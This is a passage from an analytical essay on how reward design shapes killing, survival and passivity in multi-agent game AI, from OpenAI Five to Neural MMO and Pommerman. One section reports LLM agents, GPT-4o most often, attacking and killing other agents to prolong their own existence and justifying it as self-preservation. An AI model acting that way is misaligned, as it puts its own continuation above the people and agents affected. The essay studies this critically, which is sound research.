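| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | That hero |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | That hero |
| Last hit | −0.16 | That hero |

A hero is the character a player controls, and a last hit is the blow that kills one of the computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps. Gold buys equipment, and experience raises a hero's level. The gold reward alone violates the theorem's condition, because a hero keeps that reward after spending or losing the gold. The health reward, which is not in the table above, works more like a potential, since a hero loses reward when wounded and regains it when healed.

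Berner and colleagues explain in the table that they made the kill entry negative to lower the total reward for a kill, which already brings a lot of gold and experience. The entry looks like a penalty for killing only when read on its own. They also lowered the reward for last hits, where the deduction of 0.16 still leaves about 0.4.

They don't work out the total for a kill, but it can be estimated from the game's rules. Suppose a hero whose team is not behind single-handedly kills a level-10 enemy who is the third-richest on their team and has no kill streak. The killer gets 110 gold plus 8 for each of the victim's levels, or 190 gold, according to a player's guide, *How Kill Gold Works in Dota 2*. A second payment goes to the heroes who took part. For a single killer, it is 0.9 × (126 + 4.5 × 10), or about 154 gold, according to Valve's *Product Update* (2018), the developer's notes on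 a new version of the game. The killer also gets 40 experience plus 0.14 times the victim's own, according to Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update*, which covers a version in force during OpenAI Five's training. A level-10 hero has at least 5,900 experience, according to Dota 2 Wiki's *Experience points*, so the killer gets at least 866.

| Source of reward | Amount | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
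| Killer's own gold | 190 | 0.006 | 1.14 |
| Gold for taking part | 154 | 0.006 | 0.92 |
| Experience | 866 | 0.002 | 1.73 |
| Kill entry | 1 | −0.6 | −0.60 |
| Total | | | about 3.2 |

The kill therefore earns about as much as eight last hits, and the deduction removes about a sixth of what it would otherwise bring. The total is approximate because the wiki's table comes from a later version of the game, but it is certainly positive, since the basic 110 gold alone is worth 0.66, more than the 0.6 deducted. Berner and colleagues also subtract the average of the enemies' rewards from each hero's, which gives the killer's side a further gain that this estimate leaves out.

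#### A kill against a win

Two further rules determine how much a kill counts next to a win. Berner and colleagues multiply every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes grow so powerful that the end of a match would otherwise dominate training. They also let teammates share. A setting called team spirit, τ, gives each hero

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average

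and they raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training.

Bounties grow with the victim's level, so late kills start from a higher value, about 8.3 for a level-20 victim by the same formulas. Thirty minutes into a match, the time factor cuts that to 1.8, and with full sharing each teammate gets 0.36, compared with 5 for winning. A dominant team would need about 14 such kills to match the reward for winning. Teams therefore still have an incentive to delay winning and farm the enemy, a risk the theorem implies, but it is fairly weak under this reward.

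A kill here is instrumental, in the sense used for Doom. A hero that could get the gold, the experience and the advantage on the map without being the killer would avoid the 0.6 deduction. A hero near a teammate's kill comes close to this, since it gets a share of the experience and no deduction. The team also benefits whenever a rival is missing, because it then plays five against four, whereas a frag hunter in Doom may lose a source of points.

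### Winning as the only reward

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they removed all the partial rewards and rewarded only the result of the match. They rated the agents with TrueSkill, which estimates skill from match results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a simple hand-written program scores about 100. The agent trained on results alone reached 155 and consistently beat the program, but it needed far more practice than an agent trained with the full reward. After watching its games, the researchers thought it played poorly early in a match but had learned to coordinate fights later on.

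So the agent learned to fight with no reward for kills, gold or experience, which is good evidence that fighting helps to win Dota 2. The experiment doesn't show what the −0.6 did, because it removed every partial reward at once. The researchers also had to give the agent a time horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, so the two training runs differed in more than their rewards.

Two moments in the first match against OG give some idea of how kills fitted into the full system's play. Berner and colleagues had trained small add-on networks to read predictions out of the agent's internal state. About 18 minutes in, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle of the map and advanced, with a predicted 95% chance of winning. At another point, its heroes were attacking a tower when a few defenders arrived, and most of them left to chase the defenders.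 As they left, the predictions that they would help destroy the tower dropped. They may have been after the reward for a kill or driving off a threat to the attack, but the predictions don't show which. Berner and colleagues say it is often hard to infer what such an agent intends.

### The same deduction in Honor of Kings

*Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a research version of Tencent's mobile game *Honor of Kings*, which resembles Dota 2. Two heroes face each other, and one wins by breaking through a turret and then destroying the other's crystal. The default reward again has −0.6 for killing the enemy hero and −1 for dying. Five of its seven weights are the same as OpenAI Five's, including those for gold, health and mana (the energy that heroes spend on magic). The weights probably came from OpenAI Five, so the second −0.6 is hardly independent evidence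 that the number is a good one.

However, experience has a weight of 0.006 per unit here, three times its weight in OpenAI Five's table. Gold also has a weight of 0.006, so a kill increases the total reward once it brings more than 100 units of gold and experience combined. The largest weight, 10, is on tower health, and kills help there too because a dead opponent can't defend a tower.

The two tables alone are not enough to work out how much a kill is worth, or even whether it is worth making, because that also depends on in-game rewards that the developer sets and can change. Valve's 2018 update, for example, cut the multiplier on the gold for killing a team's poorest hero from 0.8 to 0.6. A change like that alters the incentive to kill even if the agent's reward table stays the same.

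### When losing costs too much

An agent may also avoid fights that it needs to win. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, built a battle simulator in which a team of agents fights units that follow scripted rules. A match ends when one side is wiped out or time runs out. The reward has no entry for a kill. At every step all the agents on the team receive the change in

average health of allies − average health of enemies

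with each unit's health measured as a fraction of its maximum. At the end they get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The health reward has nearly the form of a potential. If both teams start unhurt and there is no discounting, it sums to the final gap in health, so damage that an enemy healer repairs earns nothing. But the gap still counts when the match is over, so a team earns more by winning with its units in good condition. A blow that kills an enemy earns no more than an equally damaging blow that leaves it alive, but it also stops the enemy from shooting.

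Lee and colleagues remark that the penalty for losing often makes agents so cautious that they avoid combat. The expected rewards suggest why. Ignoring the health reward, if a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw without fighting 0, then a team with a chance p of winning gets p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average from fighting, which is positive only if p is above one half. A team at the start of training loses most of its fights, so it may learn to avoid them before it has learned to fight. Without the penalty, fighting would be worth p, so any chance of winning would justify it. Lample and Chaplot's Doom agents had a similar problem when the penalty for shooting was too high, and stopped firing altogether.

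The simulator doesn't allow draws. When time runs out, the side with more health left wins, and if they are tied, the agents' team loses. Lee and colleagues added this tie rule to discourage strategies of surviving without engaging the enemy. Avoiding all contact earns −1, so a fight is worth trying however poor the odds. The agents still don't have to kill anyone, since a team that lands one hit and then keeps out of reach wins when time runs out.

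The health reward can keep agents from attacking. In two of the simulator's scenarios, agents must approach a stationary enemy while it fires at them with a long-range weapon. They lose reward from the moment they come within range until they land a hit, which takes precision. Lee and colleagues gave a standard learning method an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it began to win a meaningful share of matches in the harder scenario after about 15 million steps.

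A reward for kills might not be enough to make agents attack. In a game that pays 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, a team with a 30% chance of beating three enemies can expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from fighting. A bonus of 0.1 per kill would add at most 0.3, so the team would still do better to keep its distance and settle for a draw.

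## Rewarding time alive

Under a survival score, a kill helps an agent only if it lengthens the agent's own life. The rules about food, weapons and new arrivals determine whether it does. The first version of Neural MMO is a useful example because its rules are simple enough to calculate the effect of a kill.

In *Neural MMO*, agents get a reward of 1 for each step alive, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent starts with 32 food, 32 water and 10 health, and uses up one food and one water per step. It loses one health per step if either has run out and two if both have, so an agent that found nothing would last 37 steps. Moving onto a forest tile gives it 5 food and empties the tile. Moving next to water gives it 5 water, and the source never runs out.

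Food is the scarce resource. A stripped tile has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step, so regrowth takes 40 steps on average. An agent that eats from a tile the moment it regrows gets only 5 food every 40 steps, an eighth of what it needs, so each agent needs at least eight forest tiles to itself. Survival is trivial for an agent alone on the map, but the experiments put up to 128 agents in one world.

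At each step an agent can also attack, in one of three ways:

| Attack | Damage | Reach | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 10 | 1 tile | None |
| Ranged | 2 | 2 tiles | None |
| Mage | 1 | 3 tiles | Target cannot move for two steps |

Each point of damage also transfers one food and one water from the victim to the attacker. The designers added this to encourage fighting.

### How a kill could lengthen life

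An attacker can survive on the food and water it takes from its victim. An agent starts with 10 health, so killing it takes about 10 damage and yields at most about 10 food and 10 water. This is enough for ten steps, as much as two forest tiles and two visits to the water provide.

Killing a rival also removes a threat. One melee blow kills an agent with 10 health, so whoever strikes first in a close fight wins, and an agent on the next tile is dangerous as long as it stays there.

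Finally, killing a rival leaves more food for the survivors. *Neural MMO v1.3*, the 2020 version, lists this among the rewards of fighting, where agents attack their neighbors to "pilfer their resources and cull the competition". However, culling is a weaker incentive than it sounds, because any agent nearby can eat the food that the victim would have eaten, while only the attacker takes the risk.

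The game also adds one agent per step whenever a world is below its population cap. In a full world, a newcomer that starts with 32 food replaces a killed agent almost at once. In a world that is still filling up, a kill delays reaching the cap by only one step. The killer may have fewer agents nearby for a while, because newcomers appear at random places along the edge of the map. It can't kill them as they appear, because they are immune to attack for their first 15 steps.

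Crowding shortens agents' lives. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained in small populations starved when the population cap was higher. But killing one neighbor does little to relieve crowding when new agents replace those that die.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an agent expects to live another L steps if it doesn't attack. If it does attack, there are three possible results:

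- With probability p, it kills its rival and gains g extra steps of life.
- With probability q, it dies at once and loses all L steps.
- Otherwise, nothing changes.

Its expected remaining life after choosing to attack is

p(L + g) + (1 − p − q)L = L + pg − qL

so the attack pays if pg > qL. For an agent with L = 100, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, g must be more than 0.1 × 100 / 0.6, or about 17 steps.

Robbery alone doesn't reach that threshold if the stolen supplies are worth ten steps of life. They may be worth more to an agent about to starve just short of a forest, since one stolen meal could get it there and let it live for a long time. They may be worth almost nothing to an agent with plenty of food around it.

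The threshold also falls as L falls. An agent with only 20 steps left needs to gain just over 3 steps from a kill. An attack that is foolish for a well-fed agent can therefore make sense for an equally skilled starving one, because the starving agent has less to lose.

A threat can also give the agent a reason to attack. Suppose the agent would live another 100 steps if left alone, but a rival beside it has a 20% chance of killing it. Its expected life is then 80 steps, and killing the rival would restore the other 20. With the same p and q, pg is 0.6 × 20 = 12 and qL is 0.1 × 80 = 8, so attacking raises the agent's expected life even if the rival carries no food. Walking away might restore the same 20 steps at less risk. If it wouldn't, the rival may have the same reason to attack, and each agent's readiness to strike first makes it more dangerous to the other.

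#### The effect of discounting

These calculations ignore discounting. An agent that attacks risks losing steps that start immediately, while the steps it could gain come at the end of its life, where the discount is heaviest.

If the earlier agent with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 would otherwise live exactly 100 steps, those steps are worth 63.4 at a discount factor of 0.99, so a 10% risk of dying lowers the expected return by 6.3. An extra g steps are worth 36.6 × (1 − 0.99^g), and 0.6 times that exceeds 6.3 only when g is more than about 34, which is about twice the threshold without discounting.

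*Neural MMO v1.3* used a discount factor of 0.95. At that rate, no gain in lifespan would justify a 10% risk of death for an agent that would otherwise live another 100 steps. With a reward of 1 per step, those 100 steps are worth 19.9 and an endless life is worth only 20, so the agent could gain at most 0.1. That version gave −1 at death instead of 1 per step, which ranks these gambles in the same way. Its agents therefore had a strong incentive to be cautious while they were safe, but lost it once they were close to death.

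### What the first agents learned

The agents in *Neural MMO* learned to keep away from each other. As the number of agents in a world rose, they covered more of the map, and separately trained populations tended to settle in different areas. The researchers also checked how the value function, the network's estimate of how much reward an agent can still expect, changed when they placed a second agent at each nearby position. According to OpenAI's announcement, avoidance patterns shaped like a bull's-eye appeared after a few minutes of training, before the agents had learned which distances were good for fighting.

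Agents trained with combat enabled did fight. They learned to choose among the three attacks, to move sideways while fighting, and to strike opportunistically at the edge of their range. Attacking from a distance fits the inequality because it lowers q. The designers had made melee too strong on purpose, to check that agents would learn to respect it.

In tournaments with combat enabled, every population that had trained with combat easily beat every population that had trained only to forage. The foragers had never been attacked in training. Their networks had produced attack choices, but the game had ignored them, so the foragers had learned nothing about which to choose. The result shows that knowing how to fight, or how to avoid a fight, helps when other agents attack, but not that killing prolongs life in a peaceful population.

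Other features of the setup make it hard to tell how far survival alone motivated the attacks. The game automatically aimed each attack at the agent with the lowest health, so agents did not learn to choose targets. The researchers tried learned targeting only in preliminary experiments, where the value function began to respond strongly to agents within combat range. The list of attacks has no option to hold fire, although the list of moves includes standing still. An agent with a neighbor in range may therefore have attacked even when attacking had no benefit, and its main way to avoid a fight was to stay out of range.

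### Fighters among fighters

The 2021 version let agents choose their targets and added skill levels, armor and computer-controlled characters. By default, it kept the reward of −1 at death. Suarez and colleagues recorded how long agents lived and how many other agents they killed. The foragers in their comparison could not attack.

| Agent | Map | Average lifetime in steps | Average kills |
|---|---|---|---|
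| Trained forager | Small | 132 | 0 |
| Trained fighter | Small | 52 | 1.00 |
| Scripted forager | Small | 252 | 0 |
| Scripted fighter | Small | 77 | 0.69 |
| Trained forager | Large | 356 | 0 |
| Trained fighter | Large | 57 | 0.96 |
| Scripted forager | Large | 3,224 | 0 |
| Scripted fighter | Large | 426 | 0.71 |

The fighters lived much shorter lives in every pairing, but each type of agent played only against copies of itself. The fighters died young because they lived among other fighters, so their short lives don't prove that fighting is a bad way to stay alive. The table doesn't show how long a lone forager would have lasted among them. The kill counts support this explanation. Every agent eventually dies, so an average of about one kill per agent means that other agents caused nearly all the deaths.

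The scripted fighter looks for food in the same way as the scripted forager. The only difference is that it also estimates its neighbors' strength, attacks those that seem weaker, and flees from stronger attackers. Adding these abilities cut the population's average lifetime on small maps from 252 steps to 77.

The order was different when different kinds of agents competed together. Suarez and colleagues also rated agents in tournaments on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 95% of the time. The trained fighter scored 1150 and the scripted forager 900, with the scripted fighter fixed at 1500. If these ratings measure survival, the agents were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by fighting and all do worse when everyone fights. It is unclear whether they do, because the platform was also running a public contest with a broader score that included kills.

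Training on small maps followed the same course. The agents first learned to forage, and their average lifetime rose. It fell when they learned to fight each other, even though they were becoming more capable. Later they learned to target passive computer-controlled characters, which don't fight back but give combat experience and drop armor. For these targets q is close to zero, so even a small g is enough to satisfy the inequality. The agents were rewarded only for survival throughout, which is good evidence that attacking can emerge purely as a means of staying alive.

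When Suarez and colleagues put agents in teams of four with shared rewards, the agents learned nothing significant until the researchers stopped teammates from attacking each other and added a reward for attacking other agents. Because the agents were then rewarded directly for attacking, these teams provide no evidence about survival as a motive.

### Later versions of the objective

Survival was a simple goal in Neural MMO, but it gave agents little reason to use most of the game. In *Neural MMO 2.0*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) reported that a few strategies dominated and that even the best entrants to earlier contests ignored some of the game's systems. They blamed the "overly broad survival objective" for both problems.

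By 2021, the developers of Neural MMO had supplemented the objective with an optional score for achievements, such as obtaining armor, crossing the map or defeating three other players. Each achievement counted once per episode, so the third kill could earn a reward but a fourth could not. This avoids the problem with a flat kill bonus, which keeps rewarding further kills. The contest in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* ranked teams by how long they survived and added half a point for each final blow.

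The 2023 version replaced the common objective with individually assigned tasks. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) lists the 63 tasks from that year's contest. One is to stay alive for 1,024 steps, and another is to kill 20 players. Most of the others involve exploring, gaining skills, finding or using items, and trading. A kill is therefore terminal for an agent that needs 20 kills, but can only be instrumental or incidental for one that needs to reach step 1,024.

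Staying alive still mattered a great deal, because a dead agent can't finish its task. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, compares 86 submissions in worlds where every agent ran the same policy. Their rankings by average lifespan and by tasks completed had a correlation of 0.91, though part of this may reflect that better-trained agents do better at everything. Survival had been the whole objective in 2019, but it was now mostly a means to other goals.

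The entrants could add rewards of their own in training, and they disagreed about violence:

- Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, who shared first place, tried discouraging their agents from harming other players so that they would live longer. It brought no significant improvement.
- Yao Feng, the other winner, rewarded agents for inflicting damage. Feng also stopped them from attacking neutral computer-controlled characters, because those fights often got the agents killed.
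- Saidinesh Pola, in third place, gave a bonus of 0.00056 for killing an enemy and 0.03 for giving an item or gold to another player.
- Kun Zhang, in fourth, meant to penalize death but made a coding error that gave agents 0.02 for dying.

Feng's ban is a practical example of qL outweighing pg. The other choices are harder to judge because each entrant also changed the network or the training setup. Zhang's agents still did better than the baseline, probably because a dead agent can no longer earn the much larger reward of 3 for completing a task.

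Choe and colleagues kept the original objective as one of several minigames. In their Survival game, 128 agents earn a reward for every step they live, up to 1,024. To compare trained agents, however, they declared the last one standing the winner, so the agents competed on a different objective from the one they had trained on. The platform is still in use. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes a third major version, which keeps foraging and combat, and reports a training run of 640 billion steps.

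### Language models without a score

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a similar world and gave them no reward. They based the world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 when it reaches an energy source, and dies when it runs out. Agents can also send messages, share energy, reproduce, and attack each other.

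The prompts did not tell the models to survive, or to do anything else in particular, but they made survival hard to overlook. The instructions explained that an agent without energy would die, and that it could "attack and kill" others to get their energy. At every step, the prompt also gave the agent its current energy and its age, labeled as steps survived, and asked for its thoughts and feelings.

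To test behavior under extreme scarcity, they placed two agents side by side with 20 energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps. If it killed the other at once and took all its energy, it could last about 40. Killing was therefore worth a lot to an agent that wanted to live longer, and it had little life to risk. The models did the following:

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
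|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its attacks under the original prompt reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. An equally good explanation is that GPT-4o responded to whatever kind of story the prompt suggested. They also write that Gemini 2.5 Flash's attacks disappeared under the original prompt, which conflicts with their table.

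The samples were probably very small. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages and spreads for sharing also fit six trials per model. With six trials, GPT-4o would have attacked in five under one prompt and one under the other. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would have attacked in three trials under one prompt and none under the other, the figure is about 18%.

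GPT-4o sometimes explained its attacks in terms of survival. One agent wrote that it needed to act to preserve its existence, then apologized to its target and announced the attack. These explanations suggest that the model treated killing as a way to get energy, though a model's stated reasons may not have produced its choice. Prompts that said "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" gave similar results in preliminary tests, so the word "kill" probably did not cause the attacks.

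A second experiment makes a general survival drive less likely, because some models kept following an explicit instruction even when it meant dying. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure, and in one condition warned them that the only route crossed a deadly poison zone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of the scarcity trials, walked into the poison every time, as did GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o obeyed in 33.3% of the poison trials, down from 100% when the route was safe.

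The models were not scored, so these results don't show how a survival score affects an agent. The three models that attacked earned nothing by it, and the other five did not fail at any assigned task by never attacking.

### Means, side effects and bad bargains

Under an actual survival score, a kill is never terminal. The two working questions help to separate the ways it can be useful:

| What the agent gets from the kill | Does it gain if someone else kills the rival? | Does it gain if the rival was never in the game? |
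|---|---|---|
| The rival's food and water | No | No |
| Safety from the rival | Yes | Yes |
| Food the rival would have eaten | Yes, but so do its neighbors | Yes, unless another agent takes the rival's place |

Killing a rival for safety or to free up food is instrumental. The agent benefits from the rival's absence, and would benefit just as much if another player made the kill.

Robbery is less straightforward. Under the 2019 rules, a robber gains food by dealing damage and gets no extra food if the victim dies. Even if the victim were certain to die anyway, the robber would still have to strike to get the food, so by Ward and colleagues' test it intends the theft but not the death. Melee attacks raise the problem of closeness again, because the blow that takes 10 food also takes 10 health. An agent using ranged attacks could in principle stop after four hits, with 8 food gained and the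 victim barely alive. An agent that went on to kill a victim with no food left would need another reason, such as preventing retaliation.

Many deaths in these worlds involve no attack. If an agent strips a forest tile and a neighbor starves, the death is incidental, like the rival's death from thirst in the earlier example.

Killing is often not worthwhile. A healthy agent with food nearby has a large L and a small g, so even a slight risk of dying outweighs the gain, and heavy discounting makes killing even less worthwhile. Killing to reduce competition is especially unlikely to be worthwhile when a newcomer soon replaces the victim. Where a market makes a neighbor more useful alive, g is negative, so attacking would be a mistake even without risk.

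## Last agent standing and finishing order

A rank score, unlike a survival score, gives an agent a point for each rival it outlives, even if the rival's death doesn't lengthen the agent's own life.

Take four agents that play without respawning, and ignore ties. While all four are alive, none of them can be sure of finishing higher than fourth. Each death then moves the survivors up:

| Rivals still alive | Lowest place the agent can still finish in | Points already secure |
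|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fourth | 0 |
| 2 | Third | 1 |
| 1 | Second | 2 |
| 0 | First | 3 |

An agent moves up one place when a rival dies, whether it shot the rival, another agent did, or the rival starved.

An agent can gain a point either by living longer or by making its rival die sooner. Suppose the agent would die at step 220 and the rival at step 240. The agent gets the point if it lasts 21 steps longer or if the rival dies 21 steps earlier. Killing the rival at step 50 earns no more than killing it at step 219, and if the rival would have died at step 150 anyway, killing it earns nothing extra. Under this score, a kill is therefore useful only as a way of bringing a rival's death forward.

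### Paying every place or only the winner

Many designers replace the full scale with a single prize for the last agent standing. An agent then gets nothing when the first two agents die and the whole prize when the third dies, provided it is still alive. An agent can win only if all its rivals die, but it doesn't have to kill them itself. In the made-up match at the start, D came first with one kill, and would have come first with none if something else had killed A.

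Rewarding finishing order and rewarding only the last agent standing favor different behavior in a weak agent. Suppose three agents are left and one is badly wounded. If the reward depends on finishing order, the wounded agent gains a point as soon as either of the others dies, so it should hide and hope that they fight. If only the winner is rewarded, second place is worth no more than third, so the wounded agent gains from the others' fight only if the fight improves its chance of winning. It also has little to lose from making a risky attack.

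The schemes also differ in whether an agent benefits from starting with one fewer rival. Under the rank score, each agent in a game of four equally strong agents expects 1.5 points, but in a game of three it expects only 1 because it has fewer rivals to outlive. With a single prize, starting with three agents instead of four raises each agent's chance of winning from 25% to 33%.

### Letting others fight

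A kill moves every survivor up, but only the attacker takes the risk. Suppose four equally strong agents are left, and one is considering a fight that will kill one of the two fighters while the other agents look on. If it stays out and is equally likely to finish in any place, its expected score is 1.5 points and its chance of coming first is 25%. If it fights and wins, three agents remain, so its expected score rises to 2 points and its chance of coming first to 33%. If it loses, it gets nothing.

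If the agent has a chance p of winning the fight, it should attack only if 2p > 1.5 when every place earns a reward, or if p/3 > 1/4 when only the winner does. Both conditions require p to be above 75%. The onlookers gain as much as a victorious attacker without risking anything.

With n agents left, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 67% with three agents and 50% with two. A surprise attack that succeeds 60% of the time is therefore not worthwhile until only one rival remains. If every agent reasons this way, nobody attacks, and the match drags on until something else kills one of them.

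#### When the winner of a fight grows stronger

This calculation assumes that a fight leaves its winner no stronger than before. In a poker tournament, however, the winner takes the loser's chips. Players who run out of chips are eliminated, and prizes depend on the order of elimination. *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (Gilbert, 2009) analyzes a standard formula for converting chips into expected prizes. The formula sets a player's chance of coming first equal to their share of the chips. It then removes the winner's chips and applies the same rule to second place, and so on.

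Suppose four players each hold a quarter of the chips, and two of them stake everything on a coin toss. The winner now holds half. By the formula, this player's chances of finishing first, second and third are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so on the rank score they expect

3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/6 ≈ 2.33 points

The two players in the toss each had an even chance of winning it, and taking part lowered each player's expected score from 1.5 points to 1.17. The expected score of each onlooker rose to 1.83. If only first place earns points, the toss leaves each of the four players' chance of finishing first at 25%.

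Gilbert proved that, under the formula, if places below first also earn prizes, any fair bet between two players lowers both players' expected prizes and raises everyone else's. If only the winner gets a prize, the bet changes nobody's expected prize. The proof covers players of roughly equal skill, and the result can fail when three or more players bet against one another at once.

The formula is only an approximation. Gilbert cites a comparison with World Poker Tour final tables in which it slightly overestimated small stacks' chances of winning, and *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) faults it for leaving out the pressure of elimination. But the cautious play it favors is familiar to poker players. *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (2025) notes that each elimination raises the pay of everyone left, which encourages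 players to avoid aggression and let others clash.

The same formula gives the chance of winning that an agent needs before a fight to the death is worthwhile, with four equal agents left:

| | Winner of the fight gains no strength | Winner takes all the loser's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Every place pays | 75% | 64% |
| Only the winner is rewarded | 75% | 50% |

A single prize therefore rewards hiding much less when killers inherit their victims' strength, because an agent that waits will face a stronger opponent at the end. When fights leave the winner wounded, the thresholds are above 75% and hiding is even more attractive.

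### Shrinking the map

Battle royale games prevent endless waiting with a safe zone that shrinks during the match, often to nothing. Players outside the zone lose health. If a weapon reaches a distance d, two agents can stay out of each other's range only while the zone is more than d across. After that, they are within range of each other unless one leaves the zone and loses health.

In Neural MMO, fog starts to close in at step 240 and advances one tile every 16 steps, according to *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*. Agents in the fog take more damage the farther they are from safety. The map is 128 tiles wide, so at that rate the fog takes about a thousand steps to get from the edge to the middle.

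*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster version to test AI models that process images and sound as well as text. Four models control characters in a shooting game, and a toxic zone spreads inward until it covers the whole arena within five minutes. The game doesn't pause while a model thinks, so an opponent may have moved by the time it decides to shoot. The stated objective is to be the last survivor, but the score reflects opponents defeated as well as survival time. A model that hides while the others kill one another can therefore be the last survivor and still miss part of the score.

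A shrinking zone brings agents together, but whether they should then fight depends on the reward. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, makes this point and built a small arena that illustrates it. Two agents with short-range weapons look for healing items inside a circular zone that shrinks to nothing. Fanti trained them with several rewards, including these:

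| Reward | When the match ends | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step alive | When both are dead | To attack an opponent in range, but not to seek one out |
| 1 per step alive, −1 per step dead | When one is left | To avoid hitting each other |
| The same, plus 100 per kill and −100 for dying | When one is left | Inconsistent play with few kills |

The second game ends when one agent is left, as in last agent standing, but the survivor also stops earning at that moment, so its total is almost the same as the loser's. An agent that kills its opponent early therefore loses the rewards for all the steps it could still have lived. Agents in one version kept swinging their weapons at nothing and almost stopped swinging when the opponent came within reach. A prize for outliving the opponent would have reversed this incentive, since the survivor would have lost nothing by ending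 the match early.

The agents' behavior under the third reward is harder to explain. Fanti suggests that they still had more to gain by surviving than by killing. However, training used a discount factor of 0.99, so even an endless reward of 1 per step would be worth only 100, the same as one kill. A safe kill would therefore have been worth at least as much as any amount of further survival. The risk of losing 100 may have deterred the agents from trying to kill, or 10 million steps of training may have been too few, since these agents also followed the safe zone less reliably than the others.

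### Pommerman

Much of the evidence on how agents learn to be the last one standing comes from Pommerman, a research game based on the console game Bomberman. Under the rules described in *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018), four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, separated by wooden walls. At each step an agent moves, waits or lays a bomb. A bomb explodes ten steps later and kills any agent in its blast, including the one that laid it. A free-for-all ends when at most one agent is alive, and it is a draw if the last agents die together or time runs out, usually after 800 steps.

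Researchers have scored draws differently. *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu et al., 2018) gives the agent 1 for being the last one standing and −1 otherwise, even if it is still alive when time runs out. *Know your Enemy* (Weil, Czech et al., 2023) also gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but 0 for a draw.

If four equal agents fight until one is left, and the winner gets +1 while the others get −1, each agent's expected reward is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. All four would therefore do better to avoid fighting until time runs out if a draw is worth 0. Making a draw worth −1 removes this incentive, because a draw is then as bad as a loss and any chance of winning is better. The battle simulator TABX used a similar rule to stop teams from avoiding the enemy.

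#### Wins that opponents give away

Neither reward includes kills, and many agents in Pommerman kill themselves. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) calculates that an agent that lays a bomb in its starting corner and then moves at random, as an untrained agent does, has about a 40% chance of dying in the explosion. It therefore survives three such bombs only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time. In a narrow corridor with a powerful bomb, only one of the 5⁹ (nearly two million) possible move sequences gets the agent out alive.

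An untrained agent learns that laying bombs leads to death, and may stop laying them. It then can't kill anyone, but it can still win if its opponents blow themselves up. When that happens, the training algorithm strengthens whatever the agent was doing, such as standing in a corner. Kartal and colleagues call this kind of reward deceptive.

The reward correctly reflects that the agent outlasted its rivals, but it is misleading about the cause. The agent gets the same reward whether it hunted its rivals down or they would have blown themselves up anyway. *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2020) adds that having four players makes it harder to work out whose actions produced a result.

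Stalemates were also common. In matches between four copies of the game's standard scripted agent, each copy won about 20% of the time, so roughly a fifth of the matches had no winner. At a small free-for-all contest in June 2018, the best entrant won 22 of its 35 matches and the runner-up won 8, and some of the others were draws. Under the organizers' competition rules, agents replay a drawn match, and if they draw again, they play another with walls that close in until someone wins.

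#### How passive the agents became

Weil and colleagues directly measured passive play in agents that use a neural network to guide a search through possible future moves. Some networks learned by imitating a scripted agent, and some of these then continued with reinforcement learning against that agent. Others used reinforcement learning from the start. As reinforcement learning went on, the agents stood still more and more. They dodged bombs when necessary and waited for their opponents to make mistakes.

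In 1,000 free-for-all games against three scripted opponents, one version of the search produced these results:

| Training | Wins | Draws | Average length of a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78% | 7% | 189 steps |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94% | 2% | 275 steps |
| Reinforcement learning only | 82% | 7% | 332 steps |

The agents trained by reinforcement learning won more often and took longer to win, as one would expect if they were waiting for others to die. Nothing in their training penalized waiting. Weil and colleagues used no discounting, so a win at step 700 was worth as much as one at step 100.

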